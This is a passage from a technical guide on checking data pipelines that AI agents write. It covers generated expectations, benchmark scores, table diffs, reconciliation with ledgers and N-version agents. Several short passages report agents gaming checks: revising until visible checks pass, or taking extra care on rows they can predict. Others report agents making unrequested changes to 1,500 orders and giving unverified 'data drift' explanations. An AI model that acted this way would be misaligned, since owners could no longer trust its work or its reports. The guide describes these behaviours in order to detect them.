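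Nulls are the third cause. SQL treats a comparison with a null as unknown, so a search for `amount < 0` skips orders with a null amount. Adding `OR amount IS NULL` includes them. dbt's uniqueness test deliberately skips nulls, so 5,000 orders without an order number would pass it. dbt Labs recommends testing every model's key for both duplicates and nulls, which would catch those orders.

The owner can test for all three causes with known-bad tables, as when testing the verifier. dbt supports this directly. With `error_if` set to `"<1"` and `warn_if` set to `"<0"`, a test passes only if it finds at least one bad row. On a table with one partially refunded order and no refund, the misspelled refund check would find no bad rows, so dbt would report an error.

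## Generating expectations automatically and measuring what they catch

The owner of `clean_orders` can write expectations by hand because the table has only a few columns. Some production tables have hundreds, and engineers who write checks one column at a time usually cover only the important columns. Several tools therefore propose expectations automatically, using a sample of the table, the record of past runs, the column names and values, or the code that reads the table.

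### Profiling a sample

Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) can scan a table and suggest expectations. From a month of correct `clean_orders` data, they might suggest that the order number is never empty and that the status is always "completed" or "partially refunded". This covers a wide table quickly and requires no knowledge of the business.

However, a sample doesn't show which other values would be valid. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) gives the example of a column of dates from March 2019. TFDV suggested allowing only the dates in the column, which would reject April 1. A text pattern fitted to the same column ("Mar", two digits, "2019") would also fail in April. A better pattern is three letters, two digits and four digits, but the March data gives no reason to choose it. Even a simple column of dates and times fits about 3.3 billion patterns.

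On text columns from Microsoft's pipelines, Song and He found that TFDV's unreviewed suggestions caused false alarms on over 90% of columns, and Deequ's on over 20%. These figures are from 2021, and according to TFDV's documentation, developers should review the suggestions before using them. Song and He's own method uses similar columns elsewhere in the company's data lake to learn how much values normally vary. It suits codes and timestamps, which made up about 67% of the text columns they sampled, but not names or free text.

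### Learning from past runs

Past runs show how much a figure normally varies. Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Validate by-History*, describe a program that uses this record to choose expectations for each column:

1. It measures the column in every past run, for example its row count, share of filled cells and number of distinct values.
2. It turns each measurement into candidate expectations with narrower or wider limits, and estimates how often each would reject a good run.
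3. It damages copies of the column in 60 ways, based on ten common kinds of error, and records which candidates catch each one.
4. It adds candidates one at a time, preferring those that catch the most new errors relative to their false alarms, and stays within a false-alarm budget that the owner sets.

For step 2, suppose a measurement has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and an expectation accepts values within *β* of the mean. If the process hasn't changed, the expectation rejects at most (*σ*/*β*)² of good runs. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, a column is 90% complete on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Limits of 85% and 95% reject at most (1/5)² = 4% of good runs. This is the worst case, and the rate is below one in a million if completeness follows a normal curve.

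If past runs of the orders pipeline were correct, this method could expose both faults without the owner writing a rule. Each past day's orders would have included two statuses and no repeated order numbers, so a day with one status or 27 repeats would stand out.

But the record doesn't show whether a change was a mistake or intentional. If the shop stopped offering partial refunds, the check on the number of statuses would fail too. A new table also has no record. In tests on 2,000 columns from Microsoft pipelines, the method worked best with 28 days of past runs, though it did reasonably well with seven.

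Tu and colleagues assume that past runs contain no errors, because engineers usually check a new pipeline's first few runs by hand. The researchers inspected 100 of their columns and found no problems. An owner can't assume this about a pipeline that an agent wrote last week and nobody reviewed.

### Asking a language model about the columns

A language model can apply general knowledge that isn't in the table. In *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation*, Akella, Narayanam and colleagues (2025) gave a model a table's structure, column statistics and sample values, and asked it for rules. A second model turned each rule into Python. For a table of beers, the first model proposed that the `state` column must contain a real two-letter US state abbreviation, and the Python code checked the values against a separate file. A rule based only on a profile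 of the sample might have allowed only the states in the sample.

Models also propose bad rules. Akella and colleagues had to filter out rules that contradicted each other, rules that future valid data would probably break, and rules that were far too narrow, such as a latitude between 40.71271 and 40.71279. The same model wrote and filtered the rules, so it may have missed some that came from its own misunderstandings.

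The researchers tested their system on ten public tables after corrupting 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of errors found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The system had the highest F1 in 26 of 30 settings. Most production tables contain far fewer errors than the test tables, so a larger share of the same rules' alarms would be false.

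Column names alone can suggest useful rules. *An Explainable Header-Centric Framework for Large-Scale Semantic Table Interpretation* (Silva, Herrmann and Maxville, 2026) uses dictionaries instead of a language model to sort column headings into 39 types. Under its rules, an identifier should be complete and unique. This rule would catch Fault 1 in `order_id`, but it would be wrong for `customer_id` in the same table, because a customer can place several orders. Neither the column names nor the values show whether finance counts partially refunded orders.

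### Reading the code that uses the table

Code that reads a table usually depends on assumptions about its contents. PrismaDV, a research system from Berlin, tries to extract these assumptions and turn them into expectations. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, explain it with a fictional travel company that sends new bookings to several programs every night. (Schelter was also the lead author of the Deequ paper.)

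One program emails discounts to customers and crashes if a booking marked "COMPLETED" has no email address. Another trains a model and divides revenue by its standard deviation, so it fails on a night when every booking brings in the same amount. The checks Deequ suggests miss both problems and reject a rare guest category that the programs can handle.

PrismaDV generates a separate set of checks for each program:

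1. It profiles a sample of the data, recording each column's type, completeness, approximate number of distinct values, and so on.
2. A language model reads the program and lists the columns it uses, separately and together. For the discount program, these include `status` and `email`.
3. The model marks the lines that work on each column, or on values derived from it, and writes out the assumptions behind them. One might be "every completed booking has an email address".
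4. The model turns each assumption into an executable constraint. Here, `email` must be 100% complete among rows where the status is "COMPLETED".
5. PrismaDV discards constraints that don't run or that fail on the sample.

PrismaDV keeps the links between columns, lines of code, assumptions and constraints, so a reviewer can see why each check exists. The reviewer can also edit an assumption in plain English and have the system rewrite the constraint. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives an example in which the system infers that a status must be one of three values, although a fourth, "PENDING", is also valid. The omission resembles Fault 2, and correcting it takes a person who knows about the fourth status.

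Code reveals only the properties of the data that it depends on. The `daily_revenue` query adds up amounts and works whether or not any orders were partially refunded, so PrismaDV couldn't infer from it that the data must include such orders. It might infer this from a report that divides total refunds by the number of partially refunded orders, because that report needs at least one. But if the same agent wrote both the pipeline and the report, it may have made the same misreading in both. The prototype also handles only single-file programs that read one table, so it can't yet analyze joins.

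### When the agent produced the sample

All of these methods work best with correct examples. If an owner generates expectations from a single run of the agent's new pipeline, any errors in that output would pass the checks. The table below shows what each method might propose for `clean_orders`.

| Source | From correct tables | From tables with both faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sample profile | The status is "completed" or "partially refunded", and every order number is unique | The status is "completed", and about 99% of order numbers are unique |
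| Past runs | Each day has two statuses and no repeated order number | Each day has one status, and about 1% of order numbers repeat |
| Language model | Order numbers are unique, because the column's name suggests a key | Order numbers are unique, unless the model treats the repeats as normal |
| Code of the refund report | At least one order is partially refunded | Nothing, because PrismaDV discards this constraint when it fails on the sample |

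These expectations can also block a repair. If somebody later corrects the filter, a check that every status is "completed" will reject the corrected table.

Akella and colleagues remove unusual rows before the model writes any rules, so that it doesn't learn from errors. In their tests, F1 fell on every table without this step. But it wouldn't help here, because every row in the faulty `clean_orders` looks normal. The owner should generate expectations only from a table that somebody has checked.

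### What PrismaDV caught

Chen and colleagues tested PrismaDV on five public datasets and 60 Python programs that read them. They made 25 damaged copies of each dataset, or 125 batches in all. A language model wrote the programs and assertions stating what each program needed from its data, and people reviewed them. A batch counted as bad for a program if it crashed the program or violated one of its assertions. The researchers removed the assertions before giving PrismaDV the code.

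Each program had 25 batches to accept or reject, which gives 1,500 decisions. The batch was bad in 673 of these and good in 827. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the paper's counts, and the last two are the paper's reported scores.

| Method | Bad batches rejected | Good batches rejected | Reported precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ's suggestions | 83% | 84% | 65.8% | 14.4% |
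| TFDV's suggestions | 68% | 57% | 65.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5, one prompt | 98% | 91% | 80.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5, prompt with two examples | 91% | 77% | 75.8% | 21.4% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-5 | 92% | 78% | 78.6% | 20.3% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 55% | 14% | 70.5% | 86.6% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 33% | 81.7% | 67.0% |

PrismaDV with GPT-5 rejected only 368 of the 673 bad batches, or 55%, and accepted 715 of the 827 good ones, or 86%. The paper reports a recall of 86.6% and describes its scores as measuring the detection of bad batches. Based on these counts, however, "recall" is the share of good batches accepted, and "precision" is the share of accepted batches that were good. (The small differences probably come from averaging over the five datasets.) An owner who took 86.6% as the catch rate would expect to miss about one bad batch in seven instead of nearly half.

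PrismaDV was still much better than the other methods at separating good batches from bad ones. The checks Deequ suggested rejected good and bad batches at almost the same rate, so their results were almost no help in predicting whether a particular program would work. The prompted models caught nearly all the bad batches but also rejected most of the good ones.

The choice of score also affects which model ranks first inside PrismaDV. GPT-5 has the highest reported F1, at 77.4%. If F1 instead measures detection of bad batches, calculated from the total counts, GPT-5 ranks last of the five models at 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first at 72%. An owner more worried about silent errors than delays would prefer the second ranking.

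It isn't clear which part of PrismaDV accounts for its advantage. Removing the step that infers assumptions lowered F1 by only 0.17 percentage points, and removing the analysis of code lines lowered it by 0.48. Chen and colleagues didn't test the system without its last step, which discards constraints that fail on the sample. In a smaller test, they noticed that prompted models and coding agents often wrote the correct constraint but added others that didn't hold on the data. The last step may therefore explain much of the advantage, and it is simple enough for an owner to apply to expectations from any source, as long as the sample is correct.

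### What the benchmark leaves out

All 125 batches contained injected errors, and a batch counted as "good" if its errors didn't affect the program that used it. Deequ's 84% therefore doesn't measure how often it would reject clean data. Deequ probably rejected some good batches because of real damage in columns the program didn't use, which the owner of a table with many readers would want to know about. When Tu and colleagues tested Deequ and TFDV on unaltered production data, both raised few false alarms, but they missed many of the errors in a separate test.

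The errors are also artificial. Chen and colleagues used 19 kinds of corruption, each affecting a small part of the table, and chose where to apply them by looking at the programs' assertions. Production errors may include kinds that nobody thought to inject.

The larger limitation for an agent's work is that the benchmark treats each program as correct and tests only whether damaged input will break it. When an agent has written the pipeline, the code that produces the table may also be wrong, and PrismaDV's results don't show how often it would detect a faulty join or filter there.

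### Injecting errors into good tables

An owner can measure their own checks the same way. The test branches described earlier show whether each criterion in the verifier works at all. The owner can also estimate the false-alarm rate and the catch rate by running the checks on several correct tables and many damaged copies.

Tu and colleagues' list of ten error types is a good starting point. It includes copying values from a neighbouring column, multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000, emptying cells, changing capitalisation and altering single characters. Their system had the most trouble catching single-character changes in numeric columns, because these may barely affect the distribution. The owner should add to the list mistakes that agents make, such as joins that repeat rows and filters that omit a status.

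The size of the errors matters as much as their type. Tu and colleagues simulate changes in volume by doubling the number of rows, multiplying it by ten, or keeping only half or a tenth of them. The row count check on `clean_orders` catches all four changes, so an owner who tested it only on these large changes would measure a catch rate of 100%, even though, as shown earlier, the check misses both faults.

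A few trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the checks catch all 20 injected errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence), even for errors of the same kind. To be equally confident that a check rejects fewer than 1% of good runs, the owner needs about 300 good runs without a false alarm.

A check that has never failed provides no evidence that the tables are correct, because it may be unable to fail, like the 67 empty checks in Wu's system. For each check, the owner should inject an error it is meant to catch, and repair or delete the check if it still passes.

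PrismaDV has an optional component that applies similar reasoning to revise its prompts. For each constraint, it calculates

failure precision = failures that coincided with a program failure / all failures

A constraint that fails while the program succeeds is a false alarm. A pass is less informative, even when the program fails, because another column may have caused the failure. Constraints that have never failed receive a score of zero. The prompts this component produced achieved an average F1 of 72.8% on new batches for known programs, compared with 67.7% for prompts the researchers had tuned by hand. The difference was smaller when the programs were also new, at 67.8% compared with 66.1%.

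### How false alarms add up

Automatic generation makes it easy to create hundreds of checks, and their false alarms accumulate. Suppose an owner has 200 independent checks and each rejects 1% of good runs. The chance that a good run passes all of them is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so the checks block about 87% of good runs. To block only 5%, each check could reject no more than about 0.026% of good runs, or one in 3,900.

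Real checks are rarely independent. One late file might cause 20 of them to fail at once, and overlap like this lowers the combined rate. If all 200 always failed together, they would block only 1% of good runs. The owner usually doesn't know how much the checks overlap, but the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. Tu and colleagues' budget relies on this limit. With a budget of 5% and 200 checks, each check gets 0.025% on average.

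The owner can divide this budget unevenly among the checks. A correct `clean_orders` never repeats an order number, so the uniqueness check uses none of it, and the owner can add any number of such exact rules. Limits based on past values do use the budget, so only those that catch the most errors should block a run. The rest can give warnings.

### The same checks with a less reliable producer

The share of bad runs among those that pass depends on the producer as well as the checks. If a share *b* of runs are bad, and the checks reject a share *c* of bad runs and a share *f* of good ones, then

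bad share of accepted runs = *b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a set of checks catches 87% of bad runs and rejects 5% of good ones. A careful producer makes 1,000 runs, of which 2% are bad. The checks accept about 3 of the 20 bad runs and 931 of the 980 good ones, so about 0.3% of accepted runs are bad. If 30% of the runs are bad instead, the checks accept 39 of 300 bad runs and 665 of 700 good ones, so about 5.5% of accepted runs are bad.

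| Checks | Bad share of accepted runs, if 2% of all runs are bad | If 30% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 87% of bad runs, reject 5% of good ones | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5, at its benchmark rates | 1.1% | 18% |
| Deequ's suggestions, at their benchmark rates | 2.1% | 31% |

A 30% rate of bad runs is realistic for an agent on hard tasks, since the best agent on data-eng-bench failed about 26% of its attempts. At that rate, the checks would have to catch about 99.4% of bad runs, instead of 87%, to bring the share of bad runs among those that pass back down to 0.3%. An owner who replaces a careful engineer with an agent and keeps the same checks can therefore be much less confident that a run that passes is good.

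Rejections, by contrast, are more often justified when the producer is less reliable. With the careful producer, the checks reject about 17 bad runs and 49 good ones, so roughly one in four rejections is justified. With the less reliable producer, they reject 261 bad runs and 35 good ones, so about 88% are justified.

The calculation assumes the same catch rate for both producers, which may not be true. An agent that revises its work until the visible checks pass will have removed the errors those checks can find, so they will catch few of the errors that remain. The owner can get a more realistic estimate by reviewing a random sample of the agent's accepted runs by hand, and should repeat the review after switching models.

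## Comparing the new tables with the old ones and with independent figures

When an agent rewrites an existing pipeline, the old code has already produced a result for every order. The owner can run the old and new code on the same pinned version of the source tables and compare the two outputs row by row.

Unless the old and new code read the same snapshot of the source tables, a difference in their outputs may come from the data instead of the code. *How Uber Migrated from Hive to Spark SQL for ETL Workloads* (Kakwani, Acharya and Khandelwal, 2025) describes how Uber moved about 18,000 scheduled workflows from one query engine to another. A rule-based program, not an AI agent, translated the queries, and Uber ran the new versions alongside production until their outputs matched. Many outputs differed at first because the source tables had changed between the two runs.

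### Matching rows on the key

The comparison matches rows by key, which is the order number in `clean_orders`. It counts the orders that appear only in the new table (added) or only in the old one (removed). For orders in both, it counts the changed values in each column.

Repeated keys can defeat this method. With Fault 1, both copies of a repeated order pair with the same old row, and both match it, so a simple comparison reports nothing added, removed or changed. SQL's `EXCEPT`, which lists the rows of one table that another lacks, also misses Fault 1 because it ignores repeats. The owner should therefore count the copies of each order first:

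```sql
WITH o AS (SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS copies
           FROM old_clean_orders GROUP BY order_id),
     n AS (SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS copies
           FROM new_clean_orders GROUP BY order_id)
SELECT COUNT(CASE WHEN o.order_id IS NULL THEN 1 END)   AS added,
       COUNT(CASE WHEN n.order_id IS NULL THEN 1 END)   AS removed,
       COUNT(CASE WHEN o.copies <> n.copies THEN 1 END) AS copies_differ
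FROM o FULL OUTER JOIN n ON n.order_id = o.order_id
```

If the old table is correct, the results are:

| New table | Added | Removed | Different number of copies | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Fault 2 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both faults | 0 | 20,000 | 9,800 | 0 |

When both faults are present, the filter removes 200 of the orders that the join would have repeated. The last column assumes that each duplicated customer's two records have the same country.

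The query that counts changed values should use `IS DISTINCT FROM`, because `<>` would miss a country value that changed from "Spain" to null.

### From a list of differences to a cause

The owner should compare `clean_orders` before `daily_revenue`. Either fault changes the revenue of almost every day, so comparing daily figures shows that something is wrong but reveals little about the cause. Individual orders can be grouped by their other columns, which helps identify the cause when the fault affects every order in one group and none in another.

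| Fault | Group | Orders in the old table | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Completed | 980,000 | 0% |
| 2 | Partially refunded | 20,000 | 100% |
| 1 | Completed | 980,000 | 1% |
| 1 | Partially refunded | 20,000 | 1% |
| 1 | Orders from 2,000 particular customers | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1 | Orders from the other 198,000 customers | 990,000 | 0% |

Grouping by status immediately reveals the cause of Fault 2 but doesn't help with Fault 1, which affects both statuses equally. Grouping by customer shows that all the repeats belong to 2,000 people, and looking up any of them in the customer table returns two records.

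### Checksums for large tables

If both tables are in the same database, as a branch and production usually are, the database can join them directly. If they are in different systems, as in a warehouse migration, copying every row across for comparison is slow. Checksums avoid most of the copying. Reladiff's *Technical explanation* shows how this open-source tool compares two copies of an orders table with a million rows:

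1. It finds the smallest and largest order numbers and splits the range into ten segments of about 100,000.
2. Each database turns every row in a segment into a number, called a hash, and returns the row count and the sum of the hashes.
3. Reladiff ignores the segments where both figures match.
4. It splits each remaining segment into ten.
5. Once the segments are small enough, here 10,000 rows, it downloads their rows and compares them directly.

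If one order differs, nine of the ten original segments match and their rows stay in the databases. A single checksum for the whole table would also detect the difference, but as pgEdge's *Table diff* points out, it wouldn't show where the difference is.

This works well only when differences are rare or close together. Fault 1 affects 1% of orders, but they are scattered across the table, so a segment of 10,000 orders contains about 100 of them and almost no segments match. SYNQ's *How comparison works*, the documentation for a commercial comparison tool, gives a wrong join as an example of a fault that turns the search into thousands of queries. It recommends comparing totals by group first, then searching only the groups that differ.

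A checksum can detect changes only in the columns it covers. In Reladiff's example, it covers only the order number and the time of the last update. That can detect a failed copy, but it would miss an agent's code changing every amount if those two columns stayed the same. An owner checking an agent's work should therefore include every column. Short checksums protect only against accidents. SYNQ keeps 48 bits of each row's hash, few enough that a malicious producer could search for altered rows with the same sum, so an owner worried about malice should compare the actual values.

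Uber's engineers sometimes compared only a sample. They hashed each row's key and kept the rows whose hash fell below a threshold, which selects the same orders from both tables. A 1% sample would contain about 100 of the orders repeated by Fault 1. But it would have about a 95% chance of missing an error that affected only five orders.

### Harmless differences and what they can hide

Two correct tables can differ in ways that don't matter to their users. Ignoring those differences makes the comparison easier to read, but any way of ignoring them can also hide a real error.

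| Difference | How to ignore it | An error this could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | Match on the key | A later step takes the "first" row and now gets a different one |
| Rounding | Accept differences of up to a cent | The new code always rounds down |
| Time zones | Convert both times to UTC | The new code assigns an order to the wrong day |
| Null against empty text | Treat them as equal | The agent filled missing countries with empty text to satisfy a rule against nulls |
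| Random numbers, or the time of the run | Leave the column out | Anything wrong in that column |

Suppose the pipeline converts amounts from euros to dollars. The old code rounds to the nearest cent, and the new code drops any fraction of a cent. About half the orders lose a cent, and all of them pass a check with a one-cent tolerance. Across a million orders, revenue is about $5,000 too low, which is well within the 0.1% tolerance on the total. The mistake is detectable because every difference is downward. If half the orders had changed by a cent up or down at random, the total would typically have moved by only about $7. The owner should therefore check the average difference as well as the largest one.

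The old and new tables may record the same moment for an order but assign its revenue to different days because they use different time zones. For example, 00:30 on May 6 in Madrid is 22:30 on May 5 in UTC. The owner therefore needs to compare the date column separately.

Rounding values in both tables before comparing them is cruder than setting a limit on how much they may differ. *We automated data validation*, by Hex, which sells data analysis software, describes an agent that compares development and production tables. By default, it rounds decimals to the nearest hundredth and cuts timestamps to the hour. Growth rates of 0.0441 and 0.0389 would then both become 0.04. The comparison could also miss a 40-minute error, yet treat 10:59:59 and 11:00:01 as different even though they are two seconds apart.

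Kakwani and colleagues rounded values and allowed a tolerance because sums of floating-point numbers kept producing small mismatches. They report that this "wasn't foolproof" and that engineers still had to find and exclude some columns by hand. Engineers also had to manually exclude columns built with nondeterministic functions, which can return different results on the same input.

An owner can find most of these columns by running the old code twice on the same pinned input. Any column that differs between those two runs would have differed without the agent. The owner can repair some of them instead of excluding them. If the code numbers each customer's orders by date and two orders share a date, also sorting by order ID makes the result repeatable. For a column that records when the pipeline ran, the owner can supply the same fixed time to both versions.

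### Rewrites and intended changes

If the agent's task was to change the code without changing its results, every remaining difference needs an explanation, which may be that the old result was wrong. Uber (2025) gives an example from a later upgrade of Spark. The old version returned true when asked whether a list containing only the number 1 contained 1.34. The new version correctly returned false, but any pipeline that relied on the old answer would now produce different tables.

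Cárdenas (2026), in *How We Validated a Financial Data Migration to 0.002% Accuracy*, argues for reproducing the old behaviour first, bugs included, and correcting the bugs in separate changes rather than during the rewrite. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a remaining difference is a deliberate correction or a new mistake. His consultancy moved a company's revenue reports to a new system and found that the old one had a fiscal quarter 15 months long. It reproduced that quarter, confirmed that the results matched, and fixed it later. He reports that these comparisons found 15 bugs and unit tests found none. Both counts are from the consultancy's own account of one project.

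When the change is meant to alter the results, the owner should write down the expected differences before seeing the new table. Suppose production contains Fault 2, and finance asks for partially refunded orders to count. The owner queries the source table and finds 20,000 of them, worth $1.0 million after refunds. This gives a prediction for every line of the comparison:

| | Predicted | Found |
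|---|---|---|
| Orders added | 20,000, all partially refunded | 20,000, all partially refunded |
| Orders removed | 0 | 0 |
| Existing orders with a different amount | 0 | 0 |
| Existing orders with a different country | 0 | 1,500 |
| Change in revenue | +$1.0 million | +$1.0 million |

The agent completed the task but also changed the country on 1,500 existing orders. It may have rewritten the step that picks one record per customer, so that orders placed before a customer moved now count towards the new country. Finance might prefer this, but nobody asked for it. The change would alter revenue by country but not total revenue, so an owner who checked only the total would have approved it.

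The owner shouldn't accept the agent's explanation of an unexpected difference without evidence. Hex's comparison agent at first attributed many differences to "data drift", meaning that the source data had changed between the two builds. This was often true, but the agent hadn't checked. Hex now requires the agent to confirm that the affected records are recent enough, show a sample of them along with its SQL, and wait for a person to accept the diagnosis. Hex admits that agents still don't always follow these instructions. When both builds use the same pinned input, data drift can't explain a difference.

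### Migrations that agents carried out

ELCA's *Refactoring data pipelines with LLMs* is the clearest account of an AI migration built on such comparisons. The IT company used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move about 1,000 stored procedures (programs kept inside a database) and 100 other jobs to dbt. Tests compared each new model's output row by row with that of the procedure it replaced, and the agent used the results to correct its code.

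ELCA migrated one business area at a time and improved the agent's instructions after each. The first area took four days of close supervision. By the twelfth, the agent ran unattended for five hours and produced code that passed about 95% of the comparisons on the first attempt. An engineer still reviewed edge cases, reconciled intentional differences from the old behaviour and approved the tests.

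The 95% figure covers only the data ELCA used for the comparisons, and the article doesn't report how many errors appeared later. ELCA used the same comparisons to guide the agent and to judge its work, so an owner could hold back one month of the old outputs as a separate test.

Other projects had much weaker evidence that their changes were correct. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes an agent that updated pipelines to read from new versions of two heavily used datasets. When the instructions didn't state how the old fields mapped to the new ones, the agent guessed and was often wrong. Most of the code repositories had no tests that ran at build time, so the agent couldn't check its own work. Spotify rolled out 240 of the agent's pull requests but relied on the teams owning the pipelines to test the changes by hand.

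An agent's code may have a high acceptance rate even if nobody has compared the tables it produces. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that an agent translating code from Oracle's database to PostgreSQL had 91.9% of its tasks accepted, but most tasks reached only static checks, which read code without running it. The paper also measured how closely the structure of the translations resembled that of human ones, and it cautions that similar structure doesn't mean equivalent behaviour. For example, the correct query for `clean_orders` and the one with Fault 2 differ by only one status in a list.

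### Reconciling with figures the agent didn't touch

A comparison with the old table can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. If the production code has always left out partially refunded orders and the agent's rewrite does too, the tables match but revenue is still $1.0 million short. Reconciliation can expose this because it compares the new table with an independent figure.

For the orders pipeline, the independent figure could come from the payment ledger, where finance records the money received and refunded. The ledger shows $50.0 million for the year, and the agent's table shows $49.0 million. Even when the table is correct, the totals will rarely match to the cent. For example, a customer may order on December 31 and pay on January 2. The owner should list such orders and account for them separately instead of widening the tolerance.

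The raw orders table is another useful source. The owner starts with its total and subtracts each group of orders that the pipeline is supposed to exclude:

| | Amount after refunds |
|---|---|
| All orders in the raw table | $51.2M |
| Test orders | −$0.3M |
| Cancelled orders | −$0.9M |
| Expected in `clean_orders` | $50.0M |
| Found in `clean_orders` | $49.0M |
| Unexplained | $1.0M |

This exposes Fault 2 even if the owner never thought about partial refunds, because every excluded dollar has to be explained. Grouping the missing $1.0 million by status then helps locate the filter that removed it. But a comparison with the raw table can't catch errors in the raw table itself. If amounts arrive in cents but are read as dollars, both totals are wrong by the same factor and still agree, so the error appears only in a comparison with the ledger.

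The outside figure also has to be independent. If finance copies its revenue total from the dashboard, the check compares the pipeline with itself. Cárdenas recommends investigating even a difference of exactly zero, in case both figures come from the same source.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total. Suppose 4,000 customers have duplicate records instead of 2,000, and the agent's code contains both faults. The join adds 19,600 repeated orders, and the filter removes 20,000:

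| Status | Ledger | `clean_orders` | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | $49.0M | $49.98M | +$0.98M |
| Partially refunded | $1.0M | None | −$1.0M |
| Total | $50.0M | $49.98M | −$0.02M |

The total is off by only 0.04%, which is within the owner's tolerance, and the row count is almost right too. Splitting the total by status reveals both faults, but splitting it by month wouldn't show them clearly, if at all, because they affect every month and largely cancel out in each. The owner should therefore try several groupings, including the columns that the code filters and joins on. In Cárdenas's project, the team compared revenue by month, then by plan, then by customer, even when the monthly totals matched.

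The query he published for comparing plans drops plans that exist in only one system. It uses a full outer join to include them, but then keeps only the rows where the two amounts differ by more than a cent. A plan missing from one side has a null amount there, so the difference is also null and the filter removes the row. In the example above, the same query grouped by status would omit the partially refunded orders. Replacing a missing total with zero before subtracting fixes this.

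### A second implementation when there is no old one

If the pipeline is new, the owner can ask another agent to build it from the same request and compare the two outputs using the same row-by-row method. Every difference means that at least one version is wrong or the request is ambiguous. If the outputs match, both versions may still contain the same mistake.

Engineers of critical software have long hoped to use agreement in this way. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether they do, using 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million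 random inputs, different versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from the same few geometric calculations.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents from several companies, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 test cases, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty versions made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents.

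Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor version accounts for more than half of the single-version failures. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that version. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two versions in a group shared it.

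Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar results on 224 programming problems with clear specifications, so ambiguity can't be the main cause. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests independently, they should share 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures on average. On average, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and the proportion was higher on edge cases. Voting among three versions produced 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27% if all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Most of the twelve models are now old or small, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

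These experiments count two programs as failing together even when their wrong outputs differ, a case that comparing tables would catch. Studies of question answering come closer to measuring identical mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Two faulty pipelines would probably produce the same wrong table less often, because they can go wrong in many different ways, while the questions offered a fixed set of answers.

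It is unclear whether better models will make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. These findings could both be true, because the first concerns giving the same wrong answer to a question and the second concerns failing the same test of a program.

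A simple calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. If *r* is the chance that both versions are right and *s* is the chance that both are wrong in the same way, then

wrong share of agreements = *s* / (*r* + *s*)

Suppose each version is wrong 30% of the time. If they fail independently, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. If a tenth of those joint failures produce identical tables, the versions agree on a wrong table 0.9% of the time, and about 2% of agreements are wrong. Now suppose that when one version is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time, and that half of the joint failures produce identical tables. Then both are right 58% of the time, they agree on a wrong table 9% of the time, and about 13% of agreements are wrong. These rates are invented, but they show that when versions tend to make the same mistakes, agreement can still be evidence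 that a table is right, though much weaker evidence than it seems.

For the orders pipeline, a second agent might well remove the duplicate customers, and the comparison would expose Fault 1 in the first agent's table. Fault 2 is more likely to go unnoticed, because both agents may misread the request in the same way. Using another company's model for the second version is better than running the same model again, but it would still have only the owner's wording to interpret. If the owner can make only one independent check on revenue, the payment ledger is a better choice than a second agent's table, because it records the actual refunds and doesn't depend on how anyone reads the word "valid".

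## Sampling values that a language model filled in

Some columns can't be checked against another record. Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 support tickets a year, and a language model reads each one and assigns it a category: delivery, refund, account, product fault or safety. No other system records the right category, and no query can work it out. A person can judge any one ticket by reading it, but can't read all of them. The same is true of renewal dates that a model reads from supplier contracts. The owner of such a column can't prove that every value is right, but can estimate how many are wrong.

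### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. The owner defines an error before looking at any output. If a customer complains that a refund is late, the owner might accept only "refund", or either "refund" or "delivery".
2. The owner fixes the output by pinning one commit of the agent's branch.
3. The owner draws rows at random from that commit, using random numbers that the agent can't predict. An agent that knew the rows in advance could take more care over them.
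4. A person labels the rows without seeing the model's category, because someone who sees "refund" next to an ambiguous ticket may simply agree with it. Tickets that are hard to label stay in the sample, since leaving them out would make the column look better than it is.
5. The owner counts the mismatches and computes an upper bound on the error rate.

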